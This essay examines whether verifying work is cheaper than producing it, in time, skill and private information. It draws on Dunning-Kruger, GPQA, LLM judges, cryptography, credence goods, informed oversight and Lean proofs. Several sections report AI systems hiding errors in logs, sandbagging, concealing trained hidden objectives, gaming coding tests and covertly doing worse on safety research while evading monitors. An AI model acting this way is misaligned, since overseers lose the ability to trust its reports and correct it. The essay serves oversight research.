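Kruger and Dunning gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how well they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but put themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students lacked the skill to see how badly they had done.

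In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised the main statistical objection, which is that much of this pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than strong ones at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses they are a little above average, at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average the 12.5th percentile, will then overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points, while the top quarter, who average the 87.5th, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. A weaker version of this effect arises whenever test scores and self-estimates are both noisy and most people think they are better than average.

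This objection concerns how people rate themselves, whereas a verifier rates someone else's work. Kruger and Dunning also tested this, by bringing back 36 students from the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test and having each grade five other students' answers. The correlation between their grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The sample was small, and the difference is unsurprising, because students who believe a wrong answer will mark it as right. But the weak students' grades were still better than chance, so they had some ability to judge.

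A novice can also fail earlier, by not knowing which questions to ask. Someone who commissions a program may try every button and find that the program works. An experienced programmer would also ask whether anyone else could understand the code and change it next year. An ordinary visitor to LIGO would never have thought to ask Collins's question about power recycling, either.

Some alignment researchers think that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, so recognising expertise is about as hard as acquiring it. Others reply that a novice can often judge a particular piece of work even if they can't judge the person who did it. For example, someone who can't tell a good hacker from a bad one can still see whether a break-in worked. That is true, but somebody has already chosen the question for the novice. The novice's verdict is enough if getting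 in is all that matters, but if the break-in was also supposed to leave no trace, the novice may not think to check for traces or know where to look.

### Able people outside their own field

GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provides some evidence about people who had plenty of time and information but lacked the relevant training. David Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023, partly to support research on scalable oversight. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists and highly skilled people from other fields then attempted them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-specialists answered only 34 percent correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Specialists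 who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

Each question offered four answers, so guessing would have scored 25 percent. A person who knew the answer to 12 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 34 percent, the same as the non-specialists. To match the specialists' 65 percent, someone would have to know about 53 percent of the answers and guess the rest.

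Choosing among four answers is partly a test of recognition, since the right one is on the page. Half an hour with a search engine did little to help able people recognise it. But the questions were meant to be ones that outsiders would get wrong, and the answers came without explanations. A verifier who could read a worked solution, or question the person who wrote it, might do much better.

When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers had answered correctly and most non-specialists had not. By November 2025 Google was reporting about 92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. GPQA is no longer much of a challenge for the best models, but it is now harder for a human checker to improve on their answers. A non-specialist who accepted every answer from such a model would be right about 92 percent of the time but would catch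 none of its mistakes. To do better, they would have to find the 8 percent of answers that are wrong without rejecting many of the others.

### Can a model grade questions it can't answer?

AI developers often use language models to grade other models' answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges can identify a correct answer to a question that they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, along with correct answers and the reasoning behind them, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models produced 1,200 answers, which human experts marked right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges.

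In one version of the task, a judge saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A "reference" is an expert's own answer, which the judge can use for comparison.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, with a reference |
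|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer itself. Those questions may be harder for everyone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with a reference most of the judges did about as well on them as they had on the questions they could answer. These judges could compare two answers well enough, but without the reference they had no correct answer to compare with.

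Most of the judges retained some ability to grade questions they couldn't answer. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.30, well above chance, so there was a skill gap between checking and answering, though it was too small to rely on. Having GPT-4o write its own reference answer first lowered its agreement to 0.16 on these questions but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer.

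A reference helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues altered some of the experts' references so that they looked similar but ended in a wrong answer. On a set of questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause a similar drop. Correct references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as the experts' own, with agreement of 0.61 compared with 0.69.

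With a good reference, a weak judge can do work that would otherwise need a strong one. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, could judge better with a reference than GPT-4o could without one. But someone who knew finance had to supply the reference, and each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. Having a model write the references instead is risky, because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the existing test were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

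These judges are all models from 2024, and current models could answer many more of the questions. That would make them better judges on this test, but we still wouldn't know how well they judge questions they can't answer themselves.

### Does the verifier have to be stronger?

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small language model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They calculated how improbable the answer's wording was according to the second model, and took very improbable wording as a sign that the answer was wrong. They scored the method by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more improbable than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

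A stronger verifier helped on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The score averaged 0.78 when the verifier was much more accurate than the generator at answering the questions, and 0.59 when the two were close. The score had no clear relationship to the verifier's advantage on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

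Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different developers make different mistakes on exam questions, so a verifier can detect an error without being better overall. On trivia, by contrast, a model of similar ability may be missing the same facts. This is plausible, and would mean a verifier's ability can matter less than whether it shares the generator's weaknesses. But some of their examples are weaker evidence than they look. In one of the most successful pairings on MMLU, the two models were the same size, but the verifier answered 72 percent of the questions correctly and the generator only 56 percent.

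More importantly, none of their verifiers was less accurate than the generator it checked, so they didn't test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. When they asked the verifiers whether each answer was correct, the average scores were only 0.51 to 0.60. On the mathematics problems, the best method by far was to have the verifier solve the problem itself and check whether the two answers matched. This scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for measuring how improbable the wording was, but it only works if the verifier can do the mathematics.

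## When checking needs less private information

A verifier who is as skilled as the generator and has all the time they need may still be unable to judge the work, because the generator knows something they don't. That information is private only if the verifier couldn't work it out or look it up. For example, the plumber's unrecorded cash jobs are private, but a tax rule the accountant hasn't read is not.

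How private a fact is depends on the verifier's powers. The accountant can't detect the unreported cash from the return, but a tax examiner who can demand bank records may find some of it in an afternoon, so the examiner's problem is partly one of cost.

### What the generator knows

The cash jobs are facts about the world that the plumber was there to see. A generator may also know how the work was produced. For example, a student knows whether a friend wrote the essay, which may read the same either way. A generator may also know how hard it tried. Two surveyors can both report finding no faults in a roof, though one looked for two hours and the other for ten minutes. Finally, a generator may hold a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that is useful only because other people don't have it.

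Bank records can expose hidden income, and a history of drafts can show who wrote an essay. Effort is harder to document, because a film of a surveyor on a roof wouldn't show whether the surveyor was paying attention. When the private information is a secret key, the verifier should be able to do its job without learning it.

### Signatures and authentication codes

A *digital signature* is a number that accompanies a message and shows who approved it. The signer needs a secret key to make one, but a verifier needs only the matching public key to check it. In a toy version of the RSA system, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Using only the public key, the verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096,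 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 4, which matches the message.

A *message authentication code* also protects against forgery, but both sides use the same secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore make one. If a bank shares such a key with a customer, the bank can be confident that a payment order came from the customer, but it can't prove this to a court, because it could have made the tag itself. There is no knowledge gap here, and no cost gap either, since both sides do the same computation.

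The signer's secret is private in a weaker sense than the plumber's cash payments, because it follows from the public key. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret key from those factors. Real RSA keys commonly use 617-digit numbers, which nobody has published a practical way to factor, but enough computation would still reveal the secret. The knowledge gap in a signature therefore depends on a cost gap. A mathematical discovery could close the knowledge gap by letting anyone work out the key, but it could not reveal what the plumber's customers paid.

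### Goods that buyers can't judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only through use, such as the taste of canned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The buyer of a *credence good* can't judge its quality even after using it. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the appendix was diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way.

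Levy's brake pads are also a credence good, since they work well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. In both cases the seller usually has more skill than the buyer as well as more information. To check the work, a patient would need both access to the tissue and a pathologist's skill to interpret it. Second opinions on credence goods therefore work best when the second expert can examine the same evidence as the first.

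Economists also separate *hidden information*, what one party knows, from *hidden action*, what one party does unobserved. Effort is the standard example of a hidden action, and employers who can't observe it often pay for results instead. Suppose a sales agent closes a deal 60 percent of the time with effort and 40 percent of the time without, and would need $100 to make the effort worthwhile. A bonus of $500 per deal is just enough, because effort raises the agent's expected bonus by 20 percent of $500, or $100. The employer pays $300 on average for $100 worth of effort. The other $200 is an *agency rent*, the extra the agent earns because the employer can't see whether the agent is trying.

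With such a bonus, the employer doesn't need to find out how hard the agent worked, but this is possible only because both can see whether the deal closed. A credence good has no visible result to pay for, and a bonus for an *apparent* result rewards sellers who are good at making their work look successful.

Hidden effort is a practical concern with AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, and that OpenAI's monitoring had mostly failed to detect this.

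### Christiano's informed oversight

Paul Christiano used the term *informed oversight* for the problem of how an overseer can correctly reward an AI system that knows more than the overseer about the quality of its own action. In one example, the overseer wants an agent to produce original art and likes the painting it makes, but the agent has copied a painting the overseer has never seen. The overseer can't tell this from the finished picture, but could compare the two paintings if they knew what the agent had looked at. Finding that out might be easy if the agent consulted a database that keeps a record, but much harder if it had memorised the original during training.

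The original may not be private under the definition used here. If it hangs in a museum, the overseer could find it, given enough time, by searching through every painting on public display. If it belongs to a collector who shows it to nobody, no search will help. The agent has an advantage in both cases because it knows which painting to compare.

Arbital gives a condition under which the problem would disappear. The overseer's score has to be an *efficient* estimate of the work's value relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict whether the score will be too high or too low. An agent that tries to get the highest score will then also be trying to do the best work, as far as it can tell. Copying breaks this condition. Suppose an original is worth 10 points to the overseer and a copy nothing, but the overseer gives every attractive painting 8. An agent that copies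 can predict that its score will be 8 points too high, even if the overseer has much better taste than the agent.

In Christiano's plans for training AI, the overseer would often see everything the agent sees and have more computing power, so some readers have asked why there would still be a problem. Christiano answers that the overseer also has to *understand* everything the agent understands. An agent that defends a computer network may have learned from long experience that a certain pattern of traffic means trouble. An overseer without that experience sees nothing wrong in the same traffic. The overseer has the data but lacks the skill to read it, so informed oversight involves more than a knowledge gap.

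### Inaccessible information

Christiano later described a related difficulty. Suppose developers train a model to predict what a woman called Alice will say. They can check its predictions by waiting to hear what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but if the developers ask it what she is thinking, they have no way to check the answer. Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives them what they can check would also supply it. Anything else is *inaccessible*. For example, the balance on your bank statement is accessible, but how much money you really have may not be.

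The developers could still train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts by rewarding answers that sound plausible and fit everything they can check. A model that reports what it has worked out about Alice would do well in this training and pass every check the developers know how to make, but so would a model that works out which answer the developers would like best and gives that. Christiano thinks the second may well be easier to learn, since it needs no extra machinery for putting Alice's thoughts into words.

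Christiano calls this argument informal and suggests ways it might fail. Reporting the truth might take less computation than working out the truth and then a pleasing answer, and training might be able to exploit this difference. Researchers might also learn to tell the two models apart by examining their internals. Without some method like these, further checking of the answers won't help.

### Thirty failures and identical logs

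Such a limit can be strict. Suppose an AI agent tries to install a program on 100 computers. It succeeds on 70 and fails on 30, but its commands suppress error messages, so all 100 logs are identical. A reviewer has to say from each log whether the installation worked.

Because the logs are the same, the reviewer can't treat the successes differently from the failures. The most general thing the reviewer can do is to answer "worked" with some probability q. This is right for a share q of the successes and a share 1 − q of the failures, so the average accuracy is

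0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is highest when q is 1, at 0.7. No rule based only on the log can do better on average, regardless of how much skill or time goes into it. The best rule is to answer "worked" every time, which catches none of the failures.

Suppose each working installation is worth $1 to the user, and each failure that the user mistakes for a success costs $5. Accepting all 100 gains $70 and loses $150, so the user would do better not to use the agent. If the agent left the error messages in, the user could accept only the 70 good installations and gain $70.

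Any trace of the failures would raise the limit on the reviewer's accuracy. If ten of the failed runs left a telltale gap in the log, a reviewer who noticed it would judge those ten correctly, along with 70 of the other 90 runs, for an accuracy of 80 percent. Skill might then matter again, because it could take an expert to see what the gap means. The reviewer could also try to open the program on each computer instead of relying on the logs.

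Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues studied how training works under these conditions in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one example, an agent installs graphics software, and a person compares two runs that both went wrong, one of which has its error hidden by the agent. The person prefers that run, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues considered an agent that learns to maximise the human's *estimate* of how well it did. They proved that if this agent performs worse than an optimal agent, it must differ from the optimal agent in at least one of two ways. It may lead the human to overestimate its work more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up some performance so that the human underestimates its work less, for example by wasting time printing reassuring messages, which they call overjustification.

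A reviewer who knows that the agent hides its errors can remove the reward for doing so. If the agent left its errors visible, it would produce 70 clean logs and get credit for 70 successes. By hiding them, it produces 100 clean logs, and a trusting reviewer credits it with 100 successes. A reviewer who knows that only 70 percent of clean logs mean success would count each as 0.7 of a success, for a total of 70. The agent then gains nothing by hiding its errors, but the reviewer still can't tell which 30 computers need fixing. Lang and colleagues similarly found that a correct model of what the human can't see sometimes lets developers work out what the human wants, but sometimes leaves it ambiguous however much feedback they collect.

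*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes using large penalties to make up for rare detection. The overseer needs a method that catches forbidden actions with some nonzero probability, however small, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability. If hiding an error gains the agent 1 point and a spot check catches it once in 1,000 times, any penalty above 1,000 points means that hiding the error lowers the agent's expected score.

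The proposal works best on an agent that already knows about the penalty, because one that has to learn from experience could hide 500 errors and have about a 61 percent chance of never being caught. An honest agent would also lose more than a tenth of a point per run on average if the spot check wrongly flagged one honest run in 10,000. The spot check has to look at something other than the 100 identical logs, because a reviewer who reads only those can't punish hidden failures more often than successes.

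### Auditors with and without the training data

AI developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, including the training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps people find a flaw in a model. They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

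The researchers first trained the model on invented documents, which reported that the reward models used in AI training have 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

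| Team | Access | Total researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model's internals and training data, but without one kind of tool for interpreting internals | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The three successful teams all found some of the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 documents in one collection of training data. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the model's odd behaviours. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained the model directly to do each odd thing, a question the training data would often have settled.

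Marks and colleagues are confident that team 4 could in principle have succeeded without access to the training data. The invented documents mention a fictional Oxford study of the preferences, and the model would list all 52 when asked about the study. Team 3 learned of the study just by having the model continue from an opening line about what it should remember not to mention, and reading hundreds of the results. Team 4 never found the right question. For this model, access to the training data saved a great deal of searching but wasn't strictly necessary.

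Four teams are also too few to show much. If access had made no difference and all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that the single failure fell on the team with the least access. The teams also differed in size and experience, and team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team, which the organisers split after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, so that the others could carry on. These documents also spelled out the model's objective, which real training data may never do.

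In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each of the four in a different way. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time it ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

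With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator named the right behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the format of a conversation. This tool didn't look inside the target, and none of the tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did as well. One of them, which altered the activity to make the target more honest, reduced success to 22.3 percent because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

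More access doesn't help an investigator who can't interpret what it finds. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator lacked the skill to use it and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. These results don't show that access to the training data is of little use, because none of the tools let the investigator search that data, and all three successful human teams found their answer there.

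Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which some models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing worse than they could. Auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

### What companies withhold

Outside the laboratory, the generator often decides how much the verifier sees. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

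Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples didn't change their overall verdict, but led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That could matter a lot for later models, because limited ability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve.

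Readers of the review can't see the examples either. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during the company's review of the text, so readers at least know how far Anthropic used that right.

Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't show how much the additional data contributed.

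Outsiders had even less information in December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but they didn't say publicly which algorithms were weak. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed, according to The Record, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

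The weaknesses are not strictly private information. They follow from public mathematics, and two companies found them independently, so someone else could find them with enough thought. But a bank that has to decide this winter how quickly to replace its encryption can't wait for that, and for now has to rely on people who have seen the evidence. The British confirmation should add to the bank's confidence if the agency examined the mathematics itself, but much less if it mostly relied on what the Americans said. The public doesn't have the facts to answer Goldman's question of whether a second expert has looked into the matter separately.

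The companies could in principle prove their ability without giving away their methods. The factors of RSA-896 would show that Weis had factored the number even if Weis had kept the method secret. If one of the new weaknesses lets someone read encrypted messages, an outsider could encrypt a random message and ask the company to decrypt it. But a public test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and might help attackers decide where to look.

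### Proof without disclosure

Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if it convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Under standard assumptions, such proofs exist for every problem in NP, so a person can prove that they have a solution to a puzzle without showing it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* asks whether this is also possible when checking an AI system's work requires an oracle, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory test. For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, while the worker wants to keep their medical records private. An AI system drafts the assessment, but checking it requires a physician's judgement about those records.

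The paper proves that no method can do this for every task and every oracle, even if the verifier may take much longer than the original computation. Suppose a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes 100 tests, but won't say which one. There are 2^100 possible molecules, far too many to test, and each test result is as random as a coin toss. On average, one molecule will pass all of them, but there is about a 37 percent chance that none will.

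A cheat who has no such molecule could pick one at random, make up 100 passing results for it, and then behave exactly as an honest company with those results would. The verifier would receive the same messages from either one. Only a laboratory test of that particular molecule would tell them apart, and to order the test, the verifier has to know which molecule it is. Any check that reliably catches the cheat will therefore also reveal an honest company's secret.

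Debate doesn't solve the problem, although debaters often know things that the judge doesn't, as in experiments where only they can read a text. If both debaters know the molecule, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one of them knows it, the judge and the other debater together count as a single verifier, and the same proof applies.

The proof assumes that test results are random, but similar molecules in a real laboratory often behave alike. A check designed for a particular kind of test might use these patterns to reveal less. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every oracle.

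The paper also shows how to avoid the problem if the oracle signs its answers. In the case of the worker, the steps would be as follows:

1. The AI system asks the physician the medical questions that the assessment depends on.
2. The physician answers each question and digitally signs the question and answer together.
3. The AI system sends the employer a short zero-knowledge proof that it holds a set of validly signed answers, and that these support the conclusion "fit to work at heights".

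The employer never sees the questions or the answers. The signatures show that the answers are genuine, so the employer doesn't need to ask the physician anything, which was the step that revealed the secret. The check is also quick and, unlike debate, doesn't need an honest opponent. Unlike earlier protocols that use a single AI system, it works even when one answer could reverse the verdict. The only mathematical assumption it requires is a standard one, that nobody can feasibly find two inputs that a hash function turns into the same short fingerprint.

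The method still depends on the physician, who sees the questions and has to keep the signing key secret. A signature shows that the physician gave an answer, but the answer may still be careless. The employer no longer needs the worker's medical records, but does need to know that the physician is competent and hasn't taken a bribe.

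## How the three come apart and how one can replace another

The physician's signature means the employer doesn't need to see the worker's medical records, but somebody still has to know medicine. Checking a task can be easier than doing it in any one of the three senses without being easier in the other two, and sometimes it is easier in one sense but harder in another. The table compares checking with doing in five cases.

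| Work | Time or computation to check it | Skill to check it | Private information to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an input whose hash starts with 40 zero bits | Far less | Same | Same |
| Playing a forty-minute recital | Same | Less | Same |
| Signing a message digitally | About the same | Same | Less |
| Filling in an expense claim | Less | Same | More |
| Mixing a paint that lasts ten years outdoors | Far more | Less | Same |

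A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Each bit is zero half the time, so about one input in 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, has a hash that starts with 40 zeros. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second takes about 30 hours on average to find such an input, and anyone can then check it by computing one hash. Finding and checking use the same short program, and neither requires a secret.

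A listener at a piano recital spends as much time on the performance as the pianist, but can tell whether it held together without being able to play the piano. This counts the pianist's years of practice as skill rather than time. A listener who doesn't know the piece will miss some wrong notes, so how much easier it is to judge than to play depends on what the listener is judging.

You need the secret key to sign a message, but only the public key to check the signature. Signing and checking each take a computer well under a millisecond, and with the elliptic-curve signatures that many websites use, checking usually takes longer.

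A manager can add up an expense claim in seconds, though the employee took a week to collect the receipts. But only the employee knows whether the dinner on Tuesday was with a client or a friend. Anyone can write "client dinner" on a form whether or not it is true, so checking the claim takes private information that filling in the form did not. Filling in the form *honestly* takes the same information as checking it.

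A good chemist may mix a durable paint in an afternoon. Finding out whether the paint lasts takes ten years, but then anyone can see whether it has peeled. The manufacturer could shorten the test to a few months with strong lamps and salt spray. The manufacturer would then need someone who knows how months under the lamps compare with years outdoors, so it would save time by using more skill.

### Why a gap depends on the other two resources

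For most tasks, more than one combination of time, skill and information is enough to do the work, and more than one is enough to check it reliably. Let c_G(s, i) be the least time in which someone with skill s and information i can produce the work, and c_V(s, i) the least time in which the same person could check it. The cost gap for that person is

c_G(s, i) − c_V(s, i).

The time needed to do the work, or to check it, may be infinite if the person could never manage that job. The skill gap is the difference between the least skill needed to do the work and the least needed to check it, with time and information fixed. The knowledge gap is the same difference measured in information, with time and skill fixed. Treating skill as a single quantity is a simplification, but it is enough to show that a gap can appear or vanish when one of the other resources changes.

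Suppose an exam asks for a positive whole number x that satisfies

x³ − 414x² − 1,246x − 2,085 = 0.

The answer is 417. A mathematician knows that any whole-number solution must divide 2,085, which leaves eight positive numbers to try. A clerk who doesn't know this can use a calculator to try 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each try takes a minute, the mathematician needs at most eight minutes and the clerk needs 417.

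| | Find the answer | Check the answer 417 | Do either with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | At most 8 minutes | 1 minute | Seconds |
| Clerk | About 7 hours | 1 minute | Seconds |

In a one-hour exam without a key, this question has a skill gap, because the clerk can check the answer but can't find it in time. If the exam lasts all day, the clerk can do both, and the gap disappears. It also disappears if both people have the key, because copying 417 from the key is as easy as comparing an answer with it.

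Other exam questions offer nothing to substitute the answer into. There are 292 ways to change a dollar into smaller coins, and a marker without a key has to count them to check that answer. The marker must therefore be a mathematician, or at least someone who can count the ways reliably. With a key, a clerk can mark the question. But a candidate with the key could copy the answer from it, so when both have the same information, marking takes no less skill than answering. The clerk can replace the mathematician only because the clerk has the key and the candidates don't. The expert answers that Krumdick and colleagues gave to their language-model judges helped in the same way.

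What the key replaces depends on who uses it. It saves some time for a mathematician who could have written it, and it replaces skill for a clerk who would have got the count wrong.

### Exchanges and their limits

An answer key works only for answers that its author foresaw. If the exam asks for a proof, a candidate may find a valid one that is very different from the one in the key, and a clerk using the key will need a mathematician to check it. Writing the key also takes a mathematician's skill, though only once.

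With a certificate, the generator does work that the verifier would otherwise have to do. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK-256, a small version of a digital signature scheme that may become a US standard. Anthropic reports that one researcher developed it with Claude over a week. According to The Hacker News (2026), the published code should recover a secret key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. That is about 355 core-hours, which costs much less than a week of a cryptographer's time. A sceptic can run the code without understanding the symmetry the attack exploits.

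Anthropic's other result that month was harder to demonstrate. It made an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster, but even the faster attack would take far too long to run, so anyone checking the result has to follow the argument or test parts of it. As with software bugs, there is usually no equally short way to show that HAWK has no further weaknesses. Arbital describes the same difficulty for an overseer who wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages.

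Money can buy skill. A patient who can't read a scan can pay a radiologist to read it, but then has to choose a radiologist without the skill to judge one, which is the problem Goldman's novice faces. Paying still helps when one good choice covers many scans. It helps less when the patient lacks private information, because the radiologist knows no more than the patient about whether the hospital mixed up two scans.

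Disclosure gives the checker private information, but reading it takes time and sometimes skill. The employee could attach the emails about Tuesday's dinner to the expense claim. The manager would then spend ten minutes reading them, and might need to know the trade to tell business from shop talk. The employee also chooses which emails to attach. A comment on Arbital's page points out that rewarding people or AI systems for informative disclosure also gives them a reason to choose actions that leave them a lot to disclose, even when other actions would be better.

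Finally, a verifier can replace skill with time by splitting a judgement into small steps. A clerk can check a long calculation line by line without being able to plan it. But mistakes accumulate, so a clerk who judges 999 steps in 1,000 correctly has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error. Someone also has to confirm that the steps add up to the conclusion people care about. In mathematics, computers have largely solved the problem of accumulated mistakes, which has made it a more prominent question whether the steps establish the intended conclusion.

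### Computer-checked proofs

A formal proof spells out an argument in steps so small that a program can check each one using the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, illustrates how long such proofs can be. People took about 20 work-years to write a formal proof, about 500,000 lines long, of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 18 years to read it all, and a single line can stand for many logical steps.

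Lean, the program that most mathematicians use for this, checks the proof instead. This takes no talent for number theory, but it may take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the blogger behind Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, to look at the Fermat proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and that the code compiled only after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Still, a reader with a big enough machine can now find out whether a formal statement has a proof without understanding the proof.

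The reader still has to know what the formal statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but would reject any proof of it.

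When a mistake in wording makes a statement false, trying to prove it will normally expose the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for values of n that are multiples of four. Fermat could prove that much in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed the whole theorem.

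Many formal statements are much harder to read than this one. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know what Axiom's statement means, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. Xena calls the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would have made the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that made it easier to prove.

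Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the announced theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

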